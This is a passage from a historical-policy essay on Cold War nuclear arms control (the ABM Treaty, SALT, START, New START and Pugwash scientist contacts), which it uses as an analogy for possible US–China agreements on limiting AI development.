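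The same reasoning explains why the superpowers dealt with missiles and defences together. If a government accepted a fixed number of missiles while its rival could build any number of interceptors, its deterrent would weaken and it would have no lawful way to restore it. With interceptors limited to a few hundred, it could accept a ceiling on missiles. Both governments endorsed this reasoning in the preamble to the ABM Treaty, calling limits on defences "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms".

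### From refusal to negotiation

In September 1967, McNamara told editors in San Francisco that the arms race had a "mad momentum" and called for talks. In the same speech he announced that the United States would build a small missile defence anyway. Officials called it a "thin line", put its cost at about $5 billion and said they had designed it against China, which had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964.

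Moscow agreed to talks in the summer of 1968. A news commentary from that time, reprinted as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), credited McNamara with the breakthrough but warned that neither country would now drop its missile defence. Johnson wanted to open the negotiations at a summit, and the U.S. State Department's *Strategic Arms Control and the Abortive Summit July-December 1968* collects the papers on his plan. The plan failed because the Soviet army invaded Czechoslovakia in August, and Johnson left office the following January without holding the summit. The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, under Nixon.

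The Soviet Union changed its mind for several reasons, which are hard to separate. It was quickly catching up in land-based missiles. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) cites Vladislav Zubok's view that Moscow wanted to turn its new strength into diplomatic standing, which it could not have done from far behind. Soviet scientists who had discussed missile defence privately with American colleagues may have helped to persuade their government. Cost mattered too, since Kosygin had told Johnson at Glassboro that his government wanted to spend less on arms.

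By the time the talks were under way, the Soviet negotiators had reversed Kosygin's position. He had resisted a discussion centred on defences, but they wanted a treaty limiting them, because American defence technology was more advanced than theirs. The argument about build-ups may have convinced them, or they may equally have wanted to stop an American programme that was ahead of theirs. Either motive would have led them to the same proposal.

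### Safeguard as a bargaining chip

In 1969 Nixon redesigned Johnson's thin missile defence to protect American missile silos, and renamed it Safeguard. The Soviets had "closed the gap", he wrote to Kissinger, and were still adding missiles, while the United States was not. He also wanted Congress to pay for Safeguard so that he would have something to give up in return for a halt to the Soviet build-up.

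In August 1969 the Senate approved funding for the Safeguard missile defence system by a single vote. The war in Vietnam had turned many senators against expensive weapons, and critics doubted that Safeguard would work. The vote preserved Safeguard as a bargaining chip for arms talks with the Soviet Union, but it also showed Nixon, and presumably Moscow, how hard it would be to win approval for other new weapons if the talks failed.

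The talks went badly for more than a year. The Soviet side pressed for a treaty on defences and made demands about offensive forces that Washington would not accept, such as counting American aircraft based in Europe. Nixon had hoped the prospect of talks would make Moscow put pressure on North Vietnam, but this achieved little. By late 1970 he needed a success, according to Cameron, and the White House sped up the arms talks to show that his policy of peace was working. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced a compromise. They would sign a treaty on missile defences, as Moscow wanted, together with "certain measures" on offensive weapons, as Washington wanted.

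American officials described the bargain as a good one in *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of notes for defending the agreements. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones, with more than 1,000 missiles, within five years. The United States was planning a new missile submarine, but even at full speed could not have launched the first before 1978 or 1979. It could therefore freeze Soviet numbers for five years without giving up any new submarine it could have launched in that time. The officials conceded that the Soviet Union might not have meant to build more land-based missiles anyway, in which case Washington had made concessions for a promise that hardly constrained Moscow.

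Senator Henry Jackson, a former supporter, accused Nixon of giving away too much. Cameron finds that Nixon privately agreed with many of his critics but thought Congress had left him unable to get a better deal. In public he argued, as the arms controllers did, that both countries would be safer if they limited a wasteful and dangerous arms race. His signing the treaty is therefore not evidence that he accepted the theory behind it.

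Safeguard is a fairly rare case of a bargaining chip that its owner largely gave up. Perkovich points out that governments which build weapons to force a negotiation may end up with a larger arsenal if it fails, and that even when it succeeds, the armed forces and contractors defend some of the new weapons against cuts. Senator Stuart Symington complained in early 1972 that the administration was using SALT to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". Fist, Khan and colleagues expect a longer American lead in AI to bring leverage. But Nixon got his leverage from a system that Moscow feared and that he was prepared to limit, partly because the Senate might have ended it anyway. Fist and colleagues want the United States to keep its lead, so Beijing would have less reason to offer concessions.

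### What the two governments agreed

In the ABM Treaty, each government promised not to build a missile defence of its whole territory. It could defend two areas, each with a radius of 150 kilometres. One had to be centred on its capital and the other had to contain silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach the other country from home soil. Each area could have up to 100 interceptors on 100 launchers, and the two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The distance kept either country from joining its two sites into the beginnings of a national defence.

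Other provisions closed off ways around the limit. The two governments banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. They also banned launchers that could fire more than one interceptor at a time or reload quickly, and agreed not to give other missiles, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to hit long-range warheads. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, because a radar deep inside the country could also help guide interceptors. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk.

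In a protocol signed on 3 July 1974, the two countries cut the number of areas each could defend from two to one, which lowered the maximum number of interceptors from 200 to 100. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States chose its silo field in North Dakota, and shut the site down in 1976, within months of completing it. Interceptors around silos help missiles survive a first strike, which strengthens deterrence, while interceptors around cities reduce the harm the other side can threaten in retaliation.

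The Interim Agreement was looser. Neither government could start building new ICBM silos after 1 July 1972. The text gives no total, but the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the number each already had. A protocol set ceilings for submarine missiles, and each government could exceed its existing number only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers.

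| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, existing or under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers, maximum after replacing older ones | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |
| Interceptors, 1972 | 200 | 200 |
| Interceptors, after the 1974 protocol | 100 | 100 |

When the two governments signed, the Soviet Union had about 2,360 launchers for long-range missiles and the United States had 1,710. Washington could accept the gap because they had left out bombers, in which it was well ahead, and because it expected to have more warheads. But the gap gave Jackson an easy argument, and Congress asked that any later treaty set equal limits.

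The two sides recorded some disputes without resolving them. The American delegation tried and failed to ban mobile ICBMs, then announced that it would regard them as inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The Soviet delegation claimed the right to more submarines if Britain or France built more, and the Americans rejected this twice. The two sides agreed not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but could not agree on what made a missile "heavy". The American delegation published its own definition, which did not bind Moscow. The Soviet Union later replaced many of its light missiles with the much larger SS-19, and Americans who had relied on the American definition accused it of bad faith. The lack of an agreed definition of an AI incident could cause a similar dispute between the United States and China, especially if they ever attach obligations to the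 term.

The American delegation also linked the two agreements in a formal statement on 9 May 1972. It warned that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two countries did not reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years. They did not reach one in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another quarter of a century.

### The warheads nobody limited

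The two governments counted launchers but did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and they expressly allowed each other to modernise and replace their missiles. Engineers had by then developed the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at its own target.

The American armed forces had wanted MIRVs partly to overwhelm a Soviet missile defence. That reason largely disappeared once the ABM Treaty limited Moscow to 200 interceptors, but the United States had started putting MIRVs on its missiles in 1970 and did not stop. Negotiators had discussed banning MIRVs that year, but Washington asked for inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow was bound to refuse, and Moscow offered a production ban that would have let it keep testing until it caught up. Each side checked the other's compliance with the 1972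 limits mainly with its own satellites, which could photograph a silo but not count the warheads inside a missile.

The omission mattered because MIRVs make it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead always destroys the silo it hits. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use all its missiles to destroy its rival's. With three warheads on each missile, it needs only 334 and has 666 left. In a crisis, each side then has a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them. Missiles on submarines at sea limited this danger, because an attacker could not find them all.

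The number of warheads grew while the number of launchers stayed the same. According to Cameron, the United States had no MIRV warheads before 1970, but the Nixon administration expected it to have around 3,200 by the time the Interim Agreement expired in 1977. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s. By Perkovich's figures, its total stockpile eventually reached about 40,000 warheads, though this included short-range weapons, whose growth had little to do with SALT. In 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs when he still had the chance to prevent it.

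This makes SALT only a rough model for Amodei's speed limit. The negotiators froze a quantity that was easy to see and left each country free to improve its weapons as fast as it could, whereas a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would restrict the improvement itself. The closest equivalent in 1972 would have been a ban on testing MIRVs, which both governments discussed but neither wanted enough to agree to. A cap on the number of large data centres would be closer to what they signed, but companies might game it, as Amodei concedes of limits on inputs.

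### SALT II and the end of the ABM Treaty

The next treaty took seven years. In Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings, as Congress had asked. Each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could carry MIRVs. These ceilings were high enough to leave both sides' plans largely intact. President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, which would lower the overall ceiling to 2,250. Many senators thought the treaty favoured Moscow, and after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, which it never held. Both governments nevertheless said they would respect the limits, and broadly did so until President Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

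SALT II worked for several years without being law, while the superpowers' relations were at their worst since the Cuban missile crisis. Both could comply with little sacrifice because the ceilings were close to what each had planned, and each could see the other's launchers from space. Limits on the number of warheads came only with the START I treaty of 1991, at the end of the Cold War.

President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in June 2002 so that it could build defences against the few missiles that countries such as Iran or North Korea might one day launch. Perkovich notes that Russia was complying with the treaty at the time. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. This fits the argument that defences encourage build-ups, although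 START II had never come into force and Russia already had other reasons to keep its large missiles.

China may be the better test. The United States has since built a few dozen interceptors against long-range missiles, which would make little difference to a Russian attack with more than a thousand warheads. In 2006, though, China had only 100 to 200 warheads, and few of those would have survived an American first strike. It had more than 600 in 2026, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). Perkovich expects Beijing to describe its build-up as an answer to American threats, including missile defence, but Chinese leaders could have other motives as well. Research by Fiona Cunningham, summarised in *Back from the Brink* (Peczeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), finds China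 building weapons beyond what its own nuclear experts seem to think necessary. American defence strategy now includes Golden Dome, a planned defence of the whole country of the kind the ABM Treaty prohibited.

### The expiry of New START

New START, the American–Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Unlike the 1972 agreements, it provided for inspections and regular exchanges of data. The two governments extended it in 2021 for five years, but Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. President Putin said that the countries had signed earlier treaties in a climate of trust that no longer existed. The 1972 agreements do not fit that description well, because Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's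 main harbour less than three weeks before he went to Moscow to sign them.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 and could not legally be extended again. Putin had proposed the previous September that both countries keep to its limits for a while longer. Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying "If it expires, it expires". He also called the treaty badly negotiated. The day after it expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that limits on the United States and Russia alone could no longer produce stability while China's arsenal was growing fast and in secret, so future agreements would have to include China. China answers that the other two must first cut their much larger arsenals. In 1972 the Soviet Union had raised an objection similar to Rubio's, about British and French submarines,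 but it still signed that year's agreement.

For a while there seemed to be an informal substitute. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an arms control podcast, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal in which both sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. By the end of the six months they were not talking, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In that headline, the Russian newspaper accused Washington of letting the better become the enemy of the good. A source told the paper that Moscow saw no sense in making further proposals.

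On 19 November, during the summit in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin held the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. China and Russia said the three had agreed on a "peace declaration" reaffirming that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*). Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made the same pledge in 1985, two years before they agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Trump, Xi and Putin also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that they set no timetable and committed to no cuts. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no basis for expecting negotiations soon, and that any negotiations would have to cover everything that affects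 strategic stability, including new technologies for military use.

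## Did arms control restrain the rivalry or serve it?

Like Ryabkov today, Soviet negotiators in the 1980s wanted limits on everything that affected strategic stability, including missile defences, but they gave up most of these demands. The historian James Cameron (2025) argues in *Negotiating Primacy* that Washington had turned those talks into a way of competing with Moscow. People who cite the Cold War as a model for AI usually describe arms control as more cooperative, as does the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements Were Concluded*. In its account, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, opened SALT by calling limits a mutual interest, and the 1972 agreements began to slow the arms race.

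Some supporters of arms control are more critical of SALT. The Arms Control Wonk blog post *SALT I, Fifty Years On* describes the Interim Agreement as "riddled with loopholes". Some historians now think that the governments wanted these loopholes, rather than leaving them in through carelessness or exhaustion.

### Keeping the bomb from everyone else

Strategic stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis or by building more weapons in peacetime. The idea comes largely from a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. By 1985, Schelling was complaining that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because the two governments argued over numbers of missiles while the missiles became more accurate and carried more warheads. In his 2020 essay, Cameron argues that they would not have left the technology race alone if stability had been their main aim. He thinks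 both wanted to preserve a world the two of them dominated, and feared that changes outside their control could drag them into war.

American and Soviet leaders worried first about the future of Germany. Khrushchev twice demanded that Western forces leave West Berlin, and Cameron, following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, thinks he did so because he feared a West Germany with nuclear weapons. The 1963 test ban helped settle the German question, because a country that could not test in the atmosphere would find it much harder to build a bomb. American and Soviet officials also reached an unwritten understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and Moscow would leave West Berlin alone. McNamara told the Senate that the ban might also increase American superiority, since the United States was better at underground testing, which the ban still allowed.

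McNamara also estimated that as many as seven countries besides West Germany could soon have nuclear weapons, among them India, Japan, Sweden and Israel. China, another on his list, tested one in 1964. In 1966, Washington quietly dropped its plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. Moscow stopped asking for a treaty ban on training NATO allies to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime. These compromises opened the way to the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. India refused to sign it, and several of the superpowers' own allies suspected the two of running the world together. The complaint in The Tribune about an American–Chinese duopoly on AI is similar.

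Cameron's evidence is strongest for the agreements of 1963 and 1968, when the two governments were concerned about the same third countries. His explanation of SALT depends more on American problems, especially the backlash against the Vietnam War and the doubts of European allies. He also shows how competition could support cooperation. Successive administrations kept improving American weapons partly to convince allies that the United States would still defend them, and allies who believed this had less reason to build their own bombs.

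### What the Pentagon wanted from the ABM Treaty

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that people disagree about what arms control is for because they hold three different beliefs about what causes wars. People who blame arms makers and military culture want disarmament, and will accept a small treaty as a step towards it. Those who blame certain weapons, such as missiles that reward a first strike, want stability and prefer permanent limits. Those who blame certain states want advantage, meaning treaties that hold back the dangerous state and keep the peaceful one ahead, and they will abandon a treaty that stops doing this. Maurer thinks the treaties that last longest satisfy several of these groups.

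His main example is the ABM Treaty. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics would eventually produce a much better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build, and they wanted all twelve planned Safeguard sites. After the Senate nearly killed Safeguard in 1969, they doubted that Congress would pay for more than two, so they began to support a strict limit that would hold Moscow to about the same number. Smith wanted a low limit because he thought missile defences were dangerous whoever owned them. In April 1970 the two camps backed the same proposal for nearly opposite reasons, and the Soviet side accepted low limits in principle.

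Laird and Packard soon regretted it. That summer, the Senate seemed willing to fund more sites if they protected only missile silos, so the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. Later it proposed putting thousands of short-range interceptors beside American silos, while the Soviet Union kept only its site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger rejected this because they thought the Soviets would accept only equality. But in a May 1969 memo, Kissinger himself had wanted an agreement that "preserves 'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

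The Pentagon lost the argument over numbers but kept the right to test permitted systems and to research new kinds of interceptor. Officials at the Pentagon and on Kissinger's staff also insisted on a clause allowing either country to withdraw. When President George W. Bush used that clause to leave the ABM Treaty, people who valued the treaty for stability felt betrayed. Maurer argues that, for those who had wanted advantage, the treaty had served its purpose by holding back Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready. He argues more broadly in *Competitive arms control* (2022) that a central American purpose in SALT was to steer the nuclear competition towards areas where the United States was stronger.

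Rivals may sign arms control agreements because each expects a different benefit. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted six tons of battleships for every ten American tons. In return, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan in a strong position close to home. A government may also sign because it needs a political success at home, or because it expects to gain on its rival over time. Both sides may expect to gain on the other, in which case at least one is mistaken.

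### How Washington redefined stability

Cameron's 2025 article covers the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which began in 1982 and produced the START I treaty in 1991. By American estimates, 75 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads in 1980 were on land-based missiles, mostly in silos that an attacker could find. Only 24 per cent of American warheads were on land, and half were at sea. By Schelling and Halperin's reasoning, new American weapons that could destroy silos were at least as destabilising as Soviet ones. But President Reagan's officials presented large Soviet missiles, especially the SS-18, as the main danger. They described their own new submarine missiles, bombers and cruise missiles as stabilising, and later said the same of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile defence based partly in space.

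They adopted this language under pressure from the peace movement. In April 1982, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Reagan that he needed a dramatic proposal to "put you on the side of the Angels". Officials could be blunter in private. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said of the Soviet Union, "We want to affect their force structure." The most damaging evidence concerns mobile land-based missiles, which are hard for an attacker to find and so should reduce the temptation to strike first. American officials conceded that these missiles were harder to destroy, but for years they demanded a ban, partly because the United States could not target the Soviet ones.

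| Issue | American position, 1985 | Soviet position, 1985 | Outcome, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence and space weapons | No new limits | New limits as a condition of cuts | No new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Special cuts | No special cuts | Soviet SS-18s cut from 308 to 154 |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Ban on ranges above 600 km | Up to 880 nuclear ones each, outside the treaty and without verification |
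| Air-launched cruise missiles | Allowed | Ban on ranges above 600 km | Allowed, with generous counting rules |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Banned | Allowed | Allowed, up to 1,100 warheads |

The treaty's counting rules meant that equal limits could produce unequal forces. Each side was allowed 6,000 warheads, but the treaty counted each of the first 150 American bombers with cruise missiles as carrying ten, although a B-52 could carry twenty. A bomber with only gravity bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead. American officials thought the United States could actually deploy as many as 9,500 warheads and the Soviet Union roughly 7,000. A Soviet analysis put the figures closer together, at 8,336 and 7,380.

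Mikhail Gorbachev knew he was conceding more, and complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". He thought small advantages meant nothing when each country could destroy the other. He also wanted to cut military spending, and by 1991 he was hoping for Western financial help. Cameron concludes that the Americans prevailed because they could hold out longer. But he also reports that some Soviet diplomats thought their country relied too heavily on vulnerable silos and welcomed a treaty that would push it towards mobile missiles and submarines, so not every concession was a loss.

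Krepon (2021), an arms control analyst, judged that President George H. W. Bush achieved more in arms control and reductions than any other president. The two judgements are compatible because a treaty can remove thousands of weapons and still favour one side. Krepon described Russia after the Cold War as "badly weakened", which fits Cameron's explanation.

### Does arms control fail when it is needed?

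*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) looks at Soviet motives instead. David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official and not the historian whom Cameron follows, builds on the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when needed least. The United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain or France but doesn't need one, and it can't get a useful agreement with the enemies it does need one with, because they want something different. Trachtenberg says that Moscow signed the ABM Treaty to hold back American technology and then carried out its greatest build-up of missiles able to destroy American forces. He expects no better from China and Russia because he thinks both want to replace the international order that the United States is defending. He is willing to talk to them but warns against turning the talks into negotiations.

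The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where he is vice president, has since endorsed Dodge's similar argument that governments agree to arms control after hostility has eased. Dodge concludes that people who credit the treaties with improving relations have the order backwards.

The test ban and SALT are evidence that enemies can reach agreements. Trachtenberg has a stronger case when he doubts the results, because the Soviet Union did build up its arsenal after 1972. But the Interim Agreement had left both countries free to add warheads. Cameron's 2025 article adds that the early Soviet multiple-warhead missiles were not accurate enough to attack silos well, which Washington did not know at the time. Soviet planners also had good reason to fear for their own missiles, so the build-up may have reflected fear as well as ambition.

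Perkovich replies that arms control and political relations affect each other, and that pursuing restraint can help improve relations. The history of Berlin partly supports him. The critics are right that the political change came first, since Khrushchev gave up confrontation after his failure in Cuba, before he signed the test ban. But the understandings reached alongside the ban helped keep Berlin quiet. As the Soviet Union approached parity, it signed an agreement on the city in 1971 instead of provoking a new crisis.

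Perkovich also gives an example of a competitive proposal that led to real disarmament. In 1981 Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded Reagan to propose eliminating American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Perkovich thinks one motive was to win support in Congress for new weapons. Six years later, to general surprise, Gorbachev agreed. The proposal did little to bring him to power, but it mattered because it was already available when he wanted it. A commentary in War on the Rocks similarly argues that there is no perfect moment for arms control and that governments waiting for better relations may miss their chances. Its example, the Vienna Document, is less convincing now that Russia no longer shares information under it.

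### Pride and changing technology

*Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk a week after the Geneva talks on AI in May 2024, looks first at leaders' pride. In 1960 Khrushchev was close to seeking better relations with President Dwight Eisenhower when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. According to the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart, Khrushchev could have overlooked the flight itself, but Eisenhower humiliated him by flaunting American spying, and he felt he had to escalate. ChinaTalk suggests that Washington could offer Beijing prestige, through high-level scientific exchanges and early looks at American models, in return for some acquiescence to measures such as export controls.

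This would itself be a competitive bargain, because the United States would give China status and keep its control over chips. START is a partial precedent. Its language of parity let Gorbachev present a lopsided treaty as an agreement between equals, but he also badly needed money.

ChinaTalk also warns that the nuclear balance kept changing even after parity, with the United States gaining a new lead in precision weapons in the 1980s. New weapons took about a decade to reach the armed forces, while new AI capabilities appear every few months. The first SALT agreements took two and a half years to negotiate and START I took nine, which supports Kissinger and Allison's worry that AI would advance faster than such talks.

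The newsletter predicts that talks will produce some transparency and little else, and calls it "absurd" to think that either side would voluntarily hold back its AI development before progress had clearly levelled off. That prediction looks a little less certain now that Anthropic has delayed training its next model, but Anthropic is a company, and neither Trump nor Xi has offered to slow his country's AI development.

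### A limit proposed by the country in front

If governments sign agreements partly to gain an advantage, China will look for one in any American proposal. It has an obvious reason to suspect Amodei's speed limit, since he also wants to preserve the American lead. Suppose a Chinese company is nine months behind an American one and both are improving at the same rate. If a rule halves that rate for both, the Chinese company will need eighteen months to reach the American company's present level, so the lead, measured in time, will have doubled.

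The same rule can look unfair from Washington. A limit on using AI to improve AI mostly restrains the country whose models are good enough to do the work, and China could use the delay to catch up by ordinary research. Each government could therefore suspect the other of designing the rule for its own benefit.

One conclusion is that the precedent does not hold for China. Gorbachev accepted unequal terms while his country's economy was collapsing, and China is in no such position. Chinese officials could also be as suspicious of the word "safety" as Soviet generals were of "stability". Many Chinese developers publish their model weights, while most leading American companies keep theirs private, so a ban on publishing weights would hurt Chinese companies more even if the danger were real. Chinese officials also have a recent reason for suspicion. Perkovich writes that American administrations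 have invited China to nuclear talks on terms they knew China would reject, which helped them win money for new weapons.

Maurer's history of the ABM Treaty supports the other conclusion, that the precedent is sound if it isn't treated as a story about trust. Laird wanted an American advantage and Moscow wanted to stop a superior American system, yet both could accept the same limit. On this view, suspicion in Beijing would be normal and need not prevent an agreement if each country gained something it wanted. The two governments might even sign because they disagreed about the future. Chinese leaders might accept a temporary limit if they expected to make their own advanced chips within a few years, while American leaders might think the limit protected their lead if they expected China to fail.

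This second reading fits more of the Cold War record, but if it is right, Washington would have to offer more than a good argument about shared danger. In 1972 the United States gave up most of a missile defence that Moscow feared. Amodei offers a speed limit that would bind American companies too, but he would keep the export controls that Beijing most wants to end. An agreement that mainly preserved the American lead might also not last. Perkovich expects a country to consider cheating or withdrawing when the balance under a treaty turns against it. Even without doing either, Russia has tried since 2010 to recover much of what Gorbachev conceded. If China signed while behind, it would probably reopen the terms once it caught up.

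## What did Pugwash and other private contacts achieve, and does AI have an equivalent?

Gorbachev took much of his advice on arms control from a few Soviet scientists who knew their American counterparts well. Scientists from the two countries had been meeting privately since 1957, mostly at the Pugwash conferences, the best-known example of track two diplomacy. Many people who want similar contacts between American and Chinese AI researchers credit these meetings with helping to bring about the ABM Treaty. They are probably partly right, but the evidence is weaker than the fame of the conferences suggests.

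### From a manifesto to a conference

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much more powerful than its designers expected. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Alarm over fallout led Albert Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and nine other scientists to publish a manifesto in July 1955. They warned that the new weapons threatened human survival and urged scientists from East and West to meet. Most of the signatories were Nobel laureates, and only one, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from a communist country.

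In 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how the organisers invited people as individuals, kept the discussions private and published a statement afterwards. Early on, the participants compared what they knew about the dangers of fallout, which governments were playing down. By 1964 they had study groups on biological weapons and European security.

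The Soviet participants in Pugwash attended as individuals only in form. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash until 1973, recalls in the interview *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (Russian Peace and Democracy, 1994) that Alexander Topchiev, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the Soviet delegation in 1957. The Academy was powerful and took part in military research. In 1971 the political scientist Lawrence Scheinmann doubted that Pugwash consistently counted as non-governmental, because communist countries sent official delegations. Some of the Americans also had close government ties. Jack Ruina, for example, had run the Pentagon agency that funded research on missile defence. Rotblat thought such connections were useful because participants could discuss an idea at Pugwash before their governments took it up.

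### How the case against missile defences reached Moscow

In 1964, at Pugwash and in other private conversations, Ruina and several American colleagues told Soviet scientists that missile defences would not stop a determined attacker and would set off a race between defence and offence. They proposed a treaty to limit such defences. According to von Hippel's 1989 article *Arms Control Physics*, two of the scientists who took up the argument later helped persuade the Soviet government: Lev Artsimovich, who headed the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by former Manhattan Project scientists, also went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty.

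Kosygin was still arguing for missile defences at Glassboro, three years after the first conversations, which leaves some doubt about whether the scientists changed official policy. If they did, they did so slowly or by persuading people other than the premier.

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes the fullest case that private contacts did change policy, using Russian archives and interviews with activists and officials from both countries. A reviewer in Physics Today calls the argument powerful and notes how readily officials in Moscow and Washington dismissed the scientists as amateurs. But the written record is poor. While working on the book, Evangelista said that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to notes of a conversation with him (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*). Kraft and colleagues add that many of the relevant documents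 are still secret and that informal talks are hard to connect to decisions. Evgeny Velikhov, who later held Millionshchikov's post, has said that Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders to play down missile defence, but he was praising his own profession.

Rani examined Evangelista's case step by step in a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post on Pugwash as an example of track two. She rated the evidence that Soviet participants changed their government's view as weak but positive. She thought it equally likely that Soviet leaders would have agreed to limits without being convinced that defences were destabilising, since they had other reasons to want a treaty. She thought the talks mattered most for the Soviet decision to propose broad limits on missile defences, and had little or no effect on the agreement about offensive missiles. A historian of arms control objected that she had picked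 a famous success, which is little evidence of what track two usually achieves. She replied that she wanted to know how much such talks can achieve at best.

After Reagan announced his plan for a missile defence in 1983, a group of Soviet scientists led by Velikhov wrote to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their minds about such systems. The Federation of American Scientists answered that it had not, and Velikhov invited its leaders to Moscow. Von Hippel, then the Federation's chairman, recalls the visit in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013). Velikhov's group later argued that the Soviet Union should not build a matching system, because decoys and other countermeasures would defeat the American one at much lower cost. Velikhov was by then advising Gorbachev, who in 1985 called missile defence "sheer fantasy" and over the next two years closed most of the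 Soviet missile defence programmes.

This later episode is better evidence than the 1960s, because the link from scientist to leader is known and the policy followed quickly. It also shows the limits of such influence. Velikhov had hoped that Soviet scientists would persuade Washington, but von Hippel admits that their direct effect on the American debate was negligible. Velikhov needed to convince only Gorbachev, while his American friends faced Congress, the Pentagon and a president committed to the project. In early 1987, Gorbachev stopped making missile cuts conditional on limits to Reagan's defences. He was following advice from both his aide Alexander Yakovlev and the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who predicted that the American programme would collapse on its own.

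### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1958, American, British and Soviet scientists worked out a system of monitoring stations inside each country to detect underground nuclear tests. As soon as diplomats began negotiating, the American delegation produced new data suggesting that the system might have to be larger, and the Soviet side suspected a trick. The 1963 test ban left underground tests legal. When Gorbachev halted Soviet tests in the summer of 1985 and invited the United States to join him, the Reagan administration refused, saying among other things that nobody could verify a halt.

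That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private group might do the checking. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, had a similar plan, but the Soviet foreign ministry rejected it. Stone advised Cochran to go through the Academy instead. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Cochran's group was the only one of three with a proposal that could go ahead without the American government. The group and the Academy agreed to put seismic stations around the main American and Soviet test sites. Less than two months later, American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, 100 kilometres from the main Soviet site.

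Many members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, disliked such one-sided openness. Gorbachev then asked Velikhov whether the project should proceed. By his own account, Velikhov told him that the Americans had already arrived.

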